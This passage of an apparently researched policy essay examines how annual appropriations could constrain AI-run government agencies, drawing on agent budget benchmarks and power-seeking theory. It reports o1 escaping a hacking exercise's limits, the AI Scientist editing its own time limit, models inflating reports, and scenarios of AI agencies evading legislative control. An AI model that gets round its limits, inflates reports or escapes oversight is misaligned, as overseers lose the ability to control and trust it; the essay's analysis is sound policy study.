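Vought has also lost in court over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. In November 2025 government lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve could fund the Bureau only from profits, and the Fed had none at the time. Three district courts have rejected that reading. The latest ruling, in Oregon on 25 September 2026, also held that refusing to request the money violated the separation of powers, according to The Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026).

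### The next budget as a penalty

Congress can punish an executive in the next appropriation, which is how the framers expected the two-year clause to work. This approach has had some success with wars. In 1973 Congress cut off money for bombing in Cambodia from 15 August, and the bombing stopped. In September 2019 it gave the Pentagon more time to spend delayed aid for Ukraine so that the money would not lapse.

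Since 2025 Congress has used this power much less. According to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, Republican leaders rejected Democratic proposals to extend the life of the cancelled foreign aid and to bar late requests. The full-year appropriations that Congress passed early in 2026 did not bar them, and Trump made his second late request in September.

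Withholding money works poorly against an agency that already has plenty. From 14 February to 30 April 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had no regular appropriation, because Democrats demanded limits on its immigration officers after agents shot and killed two people in Minneapolis. But the One Big Beautiful Bill Act had already given Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion, available for several years. The department reopened without the limits the Democrats wanted, although the final deal left out money for immigration enforcement.

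Congress faces a similar choice over the war with Iran. Temporary government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and some Democrats want to refuse an extension unless it restricts spending on the war. Collins has explored a compromise that would fund replacement munitions but not further offensive operations, according to International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. Trump has asked Senate leaders to provide another $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, which would need no Democratic votes.

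Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that the new heads of the appropriations committees will insist on limits to pocket rescissions. Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, has proposed requiring OMB to release all money at least 90 days before it lapses. Such a bill would limit the president's power, and it would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

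## How would an AI-run agency spend to a deadline?

Officials who rush to spend in September want to protect their careers and next year's budget. An AI-run agency, in which AI systems made most decisions on planning, buying and operations, would face the same deadline, perhaps without those motives. The Pentagon already uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to reconcile accounts and prepare documents, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), but this work is clerical. For evidence on how AI would handle spending, we have to look at experiments that give AI agents a small budget and some tasks. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code editor.

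### How AI agents handle a fixed budget

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 304 tasks, mostly questions, with a price on every tool. A keyword search cost 18 units, a broader web search 70 and a "deep research" tool 260. Some questions needed deep research, and others could be answered with a cheap search. Ten had no answer, so the agent should have looked briefly and stopped. Four agents used a different price list, so we can compare spending only among the other three: Anthropic's Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They gave correct answers within budget on 24.0, 17.4 and 3.9 percent of the tasks, respectively.

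Wu and colleagues also varied the budget while keeping the questions the same. On 72 questions that a cheap search could answer, all three agents spent more when their budgets were larger.

| Average spending per question | Budget of 90 | Budget of 240 | Budget of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | 62 | 90 |
| Sonnet | 122 | 161 | 191 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 191 | 248 |

Sonnet and Gemini overspent the smallest budget on average. When the budget rose by 390 units, GPT-5.4 spent 56 of them, Sonnet 69 and Gemini 132, although the questions were no harder. That looks a little like an agency spending money because it is there. But even Gemini left almost half of the largest budget unused, and GPT-5.4 often failed to spend when it should have. On 115 questions that required deep research, the successful route cost about 322 units. GPT-5.4 bought the deep research tool for none of these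 questions at a budget of 202, one at 370 and three at 644. Each agent tried each question only once at each budget, so small differences may be due to chance.

An agency also has to estimate what its work will cost. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on this in four settings (a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space). The researchers let each agent work without a limit, then showed it the record up to each step and asked how much more it would need. The agent could give a range or declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that eventually failed, the models still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget.

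The agents underestimated what their work required, whereas Niskanen's agency exaggerates it. But the agents gained nothing by naming a higher figure, so the results are evidence of poor forecasting and not much evidence about honesty.

*R^3-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how models divided one budget among six problems. Each set had three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order, and the budget was 20 or 80 percent of what the model would use without a limit. Wang and colleagues compared each model's score with the score from the best division of the budget, which they calculated from the same model's results on each problem alone. The best division scored higher in 71 of 72 comparisons. When models worked without tools, it got an average of 1.16 more of the six problems right.

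No model could have known the best division in advance, so part of that gap is unavoidable. But at the looser budget, giving every problem an equal share beat at least three of the six models. The models without tools tended to spend on problems in the order they arrived. At the tight budget, models used between 21 and 53 percent of their output on the first problem, compared with an equal share of about 17 percent. Every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first.

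*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) includes the experiment closest to a lapsing appropriation. An agent receives 60 maths problems one at a time and may build at most three tools, each of which solves every later problem of the same type. Three of the eight types come up often and five rarely, but the agent does not know which, so it should wait until a type repeats before building a tool for it. Any of its three-tool allowance left at the end is worth nothing, like budget authority that lapses.

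Wang and Xu first presented the choice as a game about coloured balls. Four leading models mostly waited, making 4 to 28 percent of their commitments the first time they saw a colour. When the same models had to write working scripts for maths problems, they made 88 to 100 percent of their commitments at first sight. In Wang and Xu's simulations, waiting for a repeat earned an average of 43 points, compared with 34.6 for committing at first sight.

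Wang and Xu suspect that training causes the difference. Developers train coding models on unrelated problems, where a tool built for one has no value for the next, so the models never learn to save for later. Wang and Xu ran two of the four models with reasoning switched off, but they doubt that more reasoning would close the gap.

An agency that behaved like these models would rush to spend in October and run short by spring. The timing might also depend heavily on which model was in charge. In *WorldLeague* (2026), agents carried out physical tasks with a limited number of decisions. When they wrongly declared a task finished, two models had typically used 15 to 19 percent of that limit, and three others had used 94 to 96 percent.

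These weaknesses may not last. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained with rewards that depended on the budget. The better versions solved more tasks within budget and kept to their limits more often, whether the limit was on steps, text or tool calls.

### Would an AI agency ask for too much?

In all these experiments, the researchers set the budget, and there is no second one. An agent cannot ask for more money, lose part of next year's budget by underspending, or sign a last-minute contract to use up a balance. There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI agent requests its own budget from a funder who cannot see its costs, or manages lapsing funds over several years.

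*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) describes experiments that resemble a budget request. Researchers gave models a true number to report to a decision-maker, and an incentive to get a decision somewhat higher than that number justified. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, the gap between the decision they wanted and the justified one. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum, and with no bias the models reported the exact number. An agency that behaved this way would ask for $68 million if it needed $60 million and wanted $8 million more.

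The exaggeration did not benefit the models, because anyone who knew the bias could subtract it. But a legislature usually does not know how much an agency has added.

Whether a model tells the truth also depends on the model and the rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes an auction in which the best strategy is to bid one's true value. One small model did so in all 30 trials, while another did so in only one, though its bids were usually close. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), models stated their preferences to a system that assigned them partners. They were mostly truthful when honesty was the best strategy, but some misreported when the rules rewarded misreporting, and not always to their own advantage.

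Niskanen's agency also knows more than its sponsor. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) covers 600 simulated markets in which AI experts sold treatments to less-informed customers. In some conditions, customers could expect to lose money whatever the expert's assigned goal, even one that favoured fairness or efficiency. A public-spirited goal may therefore not be enough to protect a legislature that buys from a better-informed AI.

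It would be easy to test directly whether AI agents spend differently when leftover money will lapse. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) separates the effect of enforcing a coding agent's budget from the effect of telling the agent about it. Some agents get a placebo sentence, because any extra sentence may change what a model does. Researchers could use the same design to tell some agents that leftover money will lapse, tell others that they may keep it, and give a third group an irrelevant sentence. Every agent would then request its next budget.

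### An agency that foresees the whole year

Suppose that an AI-run agency forecasts its needs perfectly. In the earlier two-period example, with a budget of $100 million, each half of the year was equally likely to bring low need (α = 0.5) or high need (α = 1.5), and the right amounts to spend were 25 and 75. An agency that knew both needs from the start would divide the budget in proportion to them:

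x₁ = 100α₁/(α₁ + α₂)

The table calls any spending above the right amount waste.

| Need in each half | Spending without foresight | Spending with foresight | Right spending | Waste without foresight | Waste with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 33.3 and 66.7 | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Low, high | 33.3 and 66.7 | 25 and 75 | 25 and 75 | 8.3 | 0 |
| High, low | 60 and 40 | 75 and 25 | 75 and 25 | 15 | 0 |
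| High, high | 60 and 40 | 50 and 50 | 75 and 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 46.7 and 53.3 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 18.3 | 12.5 |

With foresight, the agency spends an average of 50 in each half, so the surge disappears, but it still spends all 100 every year. Average waste falls only from 18.3 to 12.5, because foresight helps in the years when the agency would have guessed wrong about the second half, but not in the year when it has too much money. When need is low throughout, the agency knows on the first day that 50 would be enough, but it spends 100 anyway because the other 50 would lapse.

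Better forecasting can remove the year-end surge without the agency returning any money, and auditors would then lose a warning sign. An agency that forecasts perfectly spends evenly whether it has twice what it needs or too little. It triples its spending in the second half only when need is low at first and high later, and in that case the increase is justified.

Bad forecasting can also remove the surge. Suppose the agency underestimates its second-half needs by a fifth, along the lines of Lin and colleagues' models. On average, it spends about 52 in the first half and 48 in the second. The surge is gone, but average waste is still 18.3.

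AI could also make the surge larger. Agencies spend early partly because contracts take staff weeks or months to prepare. An AI-run agency that could draft hundreds of sound contracts in a day could hold its reserve until the last week of September, when it would know almost everything about the year's needs, and then spend it all. Its late purchases would be better prepared than today's, but it would still have no reason to leave money unspent.

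### When spending is the measure of success

An agency's superiors may judge it by the share of its money it commits. The Pentagon committed 97.5 percent of its One Big Beautiful Bill Act money, according to The Vanguard's *Pentagon obligated $148.5B of $152.4B in OBBBA funding* (2026). Its comptroller, Jules Hurst, called this a "record-high execution rate" and credited a "mandate for rigorous fiscal responsibility", although the rate doesn't measure what the department bought.

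Lower levels of the Pentagon use the same measure. Air Force Materiel Command's *AFMC executes flawless Fiscal Year 2024* celebrates a rate of 99.9 percent. The command, which develops and maintains the Air Force's weapons, reported that it shifted money late in the year, putting $8.8 million into computer support and replacements for ageing equipment and $6 million into a retractable dome at a test site. These may have been good purchases, but the rate doesn't measure whether they were.

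The obligation rate is a reasonable thing to measure. Congress votes money because it wants something done, and an agency that commits only half of it may be neglecting its job or even withholding money unlawfully. A high rate at least shows that the agency has acted on Congress's decision.

Making an AI system maximize the rate can reward waste. In the year when need is low in both halves, an agency that returned the spare 50 would score 50 percent, and one that wasted it would score 100 percent. Human officials face the same incentive, but some dislike pointless purchases or find them too much trouble. An AI system trained on the rate alone would have no such reluctance unless its developers gave it some, and it could keep looking for something to buy until the last minute.

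*EcoAgent-Bench* gives a small example of a score that rewards spending. Wu and colleagues included two simple programs that always bought expensive help. They succeeded on 76 and 73 percent of all tasks, but on only 12 and zero percent of the tasks that called for restraint. The programs had access to the correct answers, so we cannot compare them fairly with the AI agents. But anyone who looked only at the overall score would have thought that always paying for more help was a good policy.

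Better bookkeeping could also lead agencies to spend more of their appropriations, even if their motives stayed the same. Agencies leave a small margin unspent to stay within the Antideficiency Act. The Pentagon has particular difficulty knowing exactly how much it has left because it has 149 financial management systems. If AI tools gave it reliable balances every day, it could safely leave much less unspent.

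### Resources as a means to other goals

An AI system might also use up its budget because more resources would help it achieve its other goals. Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a capable system with almost any goal would try to obtain more money, energy, materials and computing power unless its designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom (2012) developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and called it instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Niskanen had made a similar argument about public-spirited officials and their budgets.

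Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. To illustrate, suppose an agency has $10 left and can either buy chairs today or keep the money and choose one of three other purchases next year. We don't know the agency's goals, so we treat each of the four purchases as equally likely to be its favourite. Keeping the money is then best in three cases out of four.

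The theorem covers simplified worlds in which an agent knows the effects of its actions and always chooses the best one. If one action leaves open all the kinds of outcome that another does, plus others, the first action is at least as good for most goals. Here, "most" means that if any set of values an agent might assign to the outcomes is shuffled among them in every possible way, the action that keeps more options open is optimal in at least half of the shuffles.

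Critics object that developers train AI systems towards particular behaviour rather than giving them goals at random, and could include the cost of money in the goal. An AI system could then aim to do its job well without seeking every dollar it can get. Wu and colleagues include such a cost in their definition of a rational agent, which gets a reward for a correct answer and a small loss for each unit spent. The agency in the two-period example has no such loss. If it lost 0.02 for each million, the social cost of funds in the example, and could foresee its needs, it would spend 25 in each half of the low-need year and return the other 50.

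J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) raises a different objection in *Instrumental Divergence*. He allows that goals might be random and asks which choices rational agents would then favour. He finds that they would tend to leave less to chance, preserve their present goals and keep more choices open for later, but would have no general tendency to acquire resources. This weakens Bostrom's claim, though less for money than for most resources, because money is useful mainly for keeping choices open.

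The theorem also describes perfect decision-makers, while real systems have habits from training, such as the one that made Wang and Xu's models use their slots too early. Krakovna and Kramár argue in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023) that some of the incentive survives training. They rely on simplifying assumptions and study whether an agent would avoid being shut down, so their result is weak evidence about budgets.

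The evidence from real systems is mixed. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. The model found a way into the system that ran the exercise and used it to start an altered copy of the target that revealed the answer. OpenAI described this as gathering more resources to reach a goal. In the same year, *The AI Scientist*, by Lu, Lu, Lange and colleagues, reported tests of a system for automated research. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster.

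Both systems sought more resources after a limit had blocked a task they had been given. This is good evidence that an AI agent may treat a limit as an obstacle, but weaker evidence that it would collect resources it had no use for. The budget experiments show little sign of that. On almost every question that needed deep research, GPT-5.4 left enough money unspent to have paid for it, and some of the agents in *WorldLeague* stopped with more than 80 percent of their budget left. However, these agents could not have kept anything after the task, so they had nothing to gain by collecting more.

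The obligation rate is therefore a better-supported reason than resource-seeking to expect an AI-run agency to spend its whole budget. The system would only have to pursue the score it is given, and agencies already use the obligation rate as a score. Resource-seeking would require a goal that extends beyond the current year and doesn't count spending as a cost, and no experiment has yet tested an AI system with such a goal on a public budget.

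If an AI-run agency spent its whole budget, its purchases might help auditors tell whether it was pursuing a high obligation rate or resources. An agency pursuing only a high obligation rate would have no reason to prefer computers to office chairs, as long as it could sign the contract in time. An agency pursuing resources would prefer things that stay useful for many purposes, such as computers, vehicles or a flexible long-term contract. This evidence would be imperfect, since a careful human manager preparing for an uncertain year might buy the same things.

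## Could annual appropriations limit an AI-run agency or military?

Because a lapse takes only unspent money, an AI-run agency that put its spare money into computers could grow without ever holding cash. It would still have to ask the legislature for new money each year, and that could limit it if four conditions hold:

1. The agency needs new money to keep running.
2. Somebody outside the agency makes its payments.
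3. The legislature can tell a purchase for use from a purchase for storage.
4. The threat to stop funding is believable.

An agency that escapes one of these conditions may escape others too. If nobody notices it stockpiling equipment, it may accumulate enough to run for a while without new money, and a threat to stop its funding then has little effect.

### Paying people or powering computers

Agencies need a steady supply of money mainly because they have to pay people. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 provides $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, almost a fifth of its total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. An agency cannot buy a soldier's next five years of work in advance at the end of the fiscal year. Soldiers and officials will work through a shutdown of a few weeks because they expect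 their pay later, but few would work unpaid for a year.

People can also refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence as AI replaces their work, gives this as one reason governments have to respect their citizens. Police and soldiers come from the population, so they may turn against a government that harms its people too much, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automation would weaken this check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a dictator builds an army and police force of drones and robots designed to be totally loyal. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience.

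These arguments are about the future. Today the Pentagon still has to pay the staff who use AI tools. Up to 2 million people a week use its GenAI.mil platform, compared with about 80,000 who used AI before it opened, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*.

An AI workforce also costs money, but how much depends on whether the agency rents or owns it. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that American commanders get most of their AI software as a recurring service, paid for from the same operations and maintenance accounts as training and repairs. In 2026 the war with Iran drained those accounts, and a shortage that normally comes in September arrived months early. The White House asked Congress for an extra $87.6 billion in June, but set none of it aside for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software, and he acknowledges the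 company's interest in the money. Still, the software has to compete with flying hours and ship repairs every year, so an agency that rents its AI depends on the annual budget much as one with human staff does.

Once an agency owns its computers, it needs little more than electricity, cooling and repairs to run them. The Pentagon wants many more, and its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure data centres and supercomputers to replace what officials called "scattered clusters" of processors, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* gives a total of $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own.

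The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, hoped to get this money through reconciliation, outside the annual appropriations. Its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $350 billion this way, on top of $1.1 trillion in ordinary appropriations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration had assumed for the second year running that Congress would pass such a bill. The comptroller at the time said the department had used reconciliation for "kind of a one-time plus up".

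That is a reasonable description of a data centre, which an agency builds once. But if Congress pays for the building and the machines in a single vote, later Congresses vote only on money for electricity and repairs. House appropriators called the strategy "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request back into the annual bill, including money for missile defence, drones and munitions. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that these programmes need predictable yearly increases, which "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not achieve.

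### Growing without cash

Suppose an agency receives 100 every year and puts 20 of it into equipment each September. Computers go out of date quickly, so assume that the equipment loses a quarter of its remaining value each year. Its value at the end of a year is then:

value = 0.75 × (last year's value) + 20

After five years, the legislature stops all funding.

| Year | Funding | Cash at the end of the year | Value of equipment at the end of the year |
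|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 35 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 46 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 55 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 61 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

After two years without funding, the agency still has about as much equipment as it had at the end of year 2, but an auditor who checked only the cash balance would find nothing in any year.

The lapse does slow the agency down. If it could save the 20 as cash, it would have 100 after five years and could keep adding 20 a year without limit. Its equipment can never be worth more than 80 in this example, because at that value it loses 20 a year, as much as the agency adds.

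The result depends heavily on how fast equipment loses value. At a loss of 10 percent a year, the agency would hold 82 after five years and 66 after two more years without funding. At 50 percent, it would hold 39 and then 10. A legislature therefore has more control over an agency whose equipment loses value quickly.

Price is also an imperfect measure of what equipment can do. A computer may lose half its price because better ones have come out, but still do the same work as when the agency bought it. An agency that handles tax returns could keep using old machines until they broke. An army that did so would be worse off, because its rivals would be buying the better ones.

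AI could also let an agency spend more on equipment. Suppose AI systems take over work that used to cost 50 a year in salaries, and the legislature leaves the budget at 100 because it does not know about the saving. The agency can now put 70 a year into equipment instead of 20. Its stock of equipment would be 214 after five years, and 120 after two more years without funding.

The agency needs money for running costs to use any of this equipment. If those costs are 80 a year, mostly for staff, an agency without an appropriation will soon have to close. If AI systems have cut them to 10, a small sum from elsewhere would keep it open. In October 2025, $8 billion covered little more than one military payday. At an eighth of the cost, it would have lasted almost five months.

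An agency might reduce its need for annual money by buying durable goods. The bona fide needs rule would stop it from stockpiling several years' fuel for its generators, but it could buy solar panels, batteries and a reasonable stock of spare parts. It would still depend on technicians and chip makers, and usually on a power company, all of whom can refuse to serve a customer that does not pay.

### Who makes the payments?

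The US Treasury makes payments for most federal agencies, so those agencies can sign contracts but cannot pay the contractors themselves. The Defense Department is an exception because the law lets it have its own paying officers.

The Treasury relies on an agency official, called a certifying officer, to confirm that each payment is proper, and does not itself investigate whether each purchase is lawful. If a payment is improper, the officer may have to repay it personally. An AI system has no money of its own to repay with, so if an agency automated this job, Congress would have to decide which person remained liable. Someone who approved thousands of payments a day on a computer's advice could not check them in detail.

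The Treasury is outside the agency but still part of the executive branch. Its staff could refuse to pay an agency that had exceeded its authority, but they answer to a secretary whom the president can dismiss. The Treasury therefore protects the public much better from a disobedient agency than from a disobedient president.

### Telling use from storage

GAO can say that a truckload of pencils is too many because an office uses pencils at a fairly steady rate. Computing has no normal stock level, because an agency can always find work for another thousand processors, such as training a larger model or checking its decisions more often. It can therefore show a real need for them in any month. Idle machines would suggest stockpiling, but an agency that expected an inspection could keep them busy.

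Trained models and data are even harder to count. An agency could pay to train a model with one year's money and keep it indefinitely, since copying it costs almost nothing. The model might become outdated, but it would not wear out like a truck.

Congress would also have to identify which purchases involve AI. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, explain why nobody can say how much of the US defence budget goes on AI. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request listed $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. That figure includes the cost of the drones but leaves out AI in other weapons, maintenance planning and office work. Intelligence agencies can classify their AI spending, and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret.

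The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks Congress's usual checks, including appropriations, will fail when AI systems operate behind national security secrecy and even their designers cannot fully explain them. His reason is that Congress cannot oversee what it can neither see nor understand. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) calls such systems a "double black box", a term from the law professor Ashley Deeks.

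His argument is stronger for operations than for purchases. A cyberattack can be over in minutes, before Congress hears of it. But a data centre takes a long time to build and uses a lot of electricity, which auditors can measure without understanding the AI inside. Secrecy can still hide the money for a data centre, as it hid the National Reconnaissance Office's unspent billions.

Committees can ask suppliers what they have sold, but President Trump has directed federal contractors to tell the White House about such requests and coordinate with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. Auditors could lose another clue if AI forecasting removed the September spending surge.

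### Would the legislature really stop the money?

AI could make it easier for a legislature to carry out a threat to withhold funding, because no family would lose its income if Congress refused to pay for a data centre's electricity.

But an agency that has replaced its staff cannot quickly bring them back. If its AI systems pay pensions or run air defences, stopping them hurts the public at once, while the agency keeps its machines. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an agency can ask for the most money when the legislature would get nothing without a deal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on AI systems that companies use internally, warns that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations and so lose power to the companies that control it, even if nobody planned this.

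Cutting off funds can also strengthen the president. During the 2025 shutdown the administration laid off staff at agencies it wanted to shrink, including 1,446 people at the Internal Revenue Service, according to Government Executive (2025), which argued that Russell Vought had taken over the power of the purse while Congress was deadlocked. Congress reversed the layoffs in the law that ended the shutdown. In *The Power of the Purse III*, the Georgetown law professor David Super (2026) places such episodes in a longer pattern, accusing President Trump of systematically taking large parts of that power from Congress. An AI workforce would make it easier for a president to take this power, because agencies he favoured could keep running on small sums during a shutdown while those that relied on human staff had to close.

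Congress's refusal to fund an AI-run agency is most believable before the agency has the equipment. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes a new programme called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, which had no money in 2025 or 2026 and would get all of its 2027 funding through reconciliation. *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026) reports that in August Pentagon officials pressed Republican senators for another reconciliation bill, partly to speed up AI investment, and left Democrats out of the briefing. Congress had still not approved the $350 billion sought through reconciliation when Democrats won both houses in November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes a growing risk that the Pentagon will spend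 the whole year on temporary funding, which usually rules out new projects. Congress can therefore stop such a programme by doing nothing, but once the machines exist it would have to cut off their electricity.

### Disloyal and obedient agencies

An AI-run agency could escape Congress's control by pursuing goals that neither Congress nor the president chose, or by obeying the president against Congress.

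If an AI-run agency pursued its own ends, the president, the Treasury, Congress and the courts would all want to stop it. The Treasury could refuse to pay its bills, OMB could hold back its money, and the president could order technicians to replace its AI model. The annual vote would help them by denying the agency a cash reserve and making it explain its plans every year. In the example above, the agency could build up equipment worth at most 80.

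This protection fails if nobody notices the problem, and it covers only resources that the agency pays for. OpenAI's o1 got around its limits in a hacking test, and an AI agent that could do so on a larger scale might obtain computing power without any appropriation.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published by Lawfare and the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warns that AI systems in government could be too obedient. It predicts that they will be built to obey the president unless the law requires otherwise. Today officials have reasons to resist an unlawful order. The law protects civil servants who refuse to break it, a later administration may prosecute those who comply, and some officials have moral objections. Officials also leak information, and the agenda notes that the public learned of the torture at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, because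 people inside the government spoke up. It predicts that developers will design government AI systems to keep secrets.

Spending law depends on officials who resist improper instructions. The Antideficiency Act works mainly by making individual officials afraid to sign an unlawful commitment. In 2019 the Pentagon refused to keep vouching that delayed Ukraine aid could still be spent in time, and its refusal left a record for investigators. An obedient AI system might have kept giving that assurance if instructed to.

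An AI-run agency that obeyed the president could also help him or her withhold money until it lapses. Today this requires many officials to cooperate, and any of them might object or tell a reporter. *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (2025), an article about the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk ran for President Trump, warns that changing a single prompt could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group over another. Changing a prompt could just as easily delay grants until their funding lapses.

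Human staff don't guarantee that an agency will follow appropriations law either. The hold on aid to Ukraine went ahead even with human staff, and Prussia's officials obeyed their king for four years without a lawful budget. Obedience also has advantages, because voters choose the president and may reasonably expect agencies to carry out his lawful policies. The scholars worry that an AI would follow an order to ignore an appropriation as readily as an order to process tax returns, but they don't oppose AI in government, and some want it to play a large part.

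Developers can build refusals into AI systems, but the government may not accept them. Toh and Ayoub describe a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether the company could bar the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

### Ceilings and leases

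A legislature could limit what an agency owns as well as what it spends. Congress already sets the number of soldiers each year, and it could also cap the number of processors an agency has or the electrical power its data centres use. It could also make agencies rent their computers, so that they would lose access to them if the money stopped.

Suppose again that an agency has 20 a year for equipment. Under a ceiling of 40, it reaches the limit in year 3 and after that can buy only 10 a year to replace what wears out. If it leases instead, the price has to cover the equipment's yearly loss of value and a return for the owner. If a lease costs 35 a year for every 100 of equipment, 20 a year pays for equipment worth about 57.

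| Arrangement | Equipment in use, year 1 | Equipment in use, year 5 | Left after two more years without funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying without a ceiling | 20 | 61 | 34 |
| Buying with a ceiling of 40 | 20 | 40 | 23 |
| Leasing | 57 | 57 | 0 |

The ceiling reduces the agency's equipment by a third by year 5, and a military would lose that capacity while its rivals had no such limit. It also leaves the agency with 10 a year that it can no longer spend on computers. Because that money lapses, the agency has a strong incentive to spend it on something else that lasts, so Congress might have to cap vehicles and generators too.

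The ceiling's unit also matters. A limit in dollars lets capacity grow as computing gets cheaper, while a limit on capacity soon goes out of date. A limit on a building's electricity supply may be the easiest to check, but it doesn't cover computers that a contractor runs elsewhere.

Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could bar agencies from using highly capable AI systems without its approval. The Lawfare scholars ask whether Congress should go further and approve each system for particular functions. Legislators would need a way to judge whether a system was safe. Rozenshtein also warns that a president could veto such a law, interpret it narrowly or hide systems by classifying them.

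Leasing gives the agency more equipment than buying for the first four years and slightly less in the fifth. The gap then widens as the stock of an agency that buys rises towards 80, which an agency that leases could match only by paying 28 a year instead of 20. The advantage of leasing is that, if the leases are short, the legislature can be sure the computers will stop when the payments do. A five-year lease with a large cancellation charge would constrain Congress much as a multi-year contract for aircraft does.

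The more serious objection is that leasing moves power to the suppliers. Another Lawfare article describes AI as a second wave of privatisation. The first replaced public employees with contractors' employees, and this one replaces both with privately built systems. Generals would not want a supplier to be able to switch off an army's computers during a war. But a company that can refuse to serve the government restores a little of the resistance that is lost when machines replace human staff. Governments could reduce the danger of relying on one supplier by dividing the work among several, as the Pentagon did in 2022 when it awarded a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion to four companies.

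### Paying and budgeting from outside the agency

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury cannot draw money from the government's main account until the Comptroller and Auditor General, an officer of the House of Commons, has confirmed that Parliament authorised it. If GAO, which is independent of the president, had the same power in the United States, a president could not spend money that Congress had refused.

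The simplest form of this arrangement would probably be unconstitutional. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let the head of GAO decide on spending cuts that the president had to carry out, because Congress can remove that official and may not control how the executive carries out the law. Congress could instead try a payment officer with a fixed term, whom the president could dismiss only for misconduct, but the Court has become less willing to accept such protections. The arrangement would also have a drawback in emergencies. A strict payment officer would have stopped soldiers' pay in October 2025, either forcing Congress to vote or leaving the troops unpaid.

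Independent payment also does nothing about withholding. An officer who blocks unlawful payments cannot make a president spend.

Outside budgeting deals with exaggerated requests, which succeed in Niskanen's model because only the agency knows its costs. An outside office could learn an AI-run agency's costs by running a copy of the system on a sample of last year's work and measuring the computing it used, which nobody can do with human staff. If the bridge agency's true cost were 20 per inspection, the office could recommend a budget of 800 for the efficient 40 inspections, instead of the 2,500 that the agency obtained.

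The copy would need the agency's data, and the agency might choose easy cases for the sample. An estimate that was too low could leave the agency short of money before the year ended, and the AI models in the budget experiments usually underestimated their own costs. Whom the office works for matters even more. OMB already revises agencies' requests before they go to Congress, which helps restrain a self-serving agency, but a president who wanted an agency to accumulate computers would tell OMB to approve the request. To guard against that, the office would have to work for Congress, as the Congressional Budget Office does, and would need access to classified systems.

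### AI auditors for the legislature

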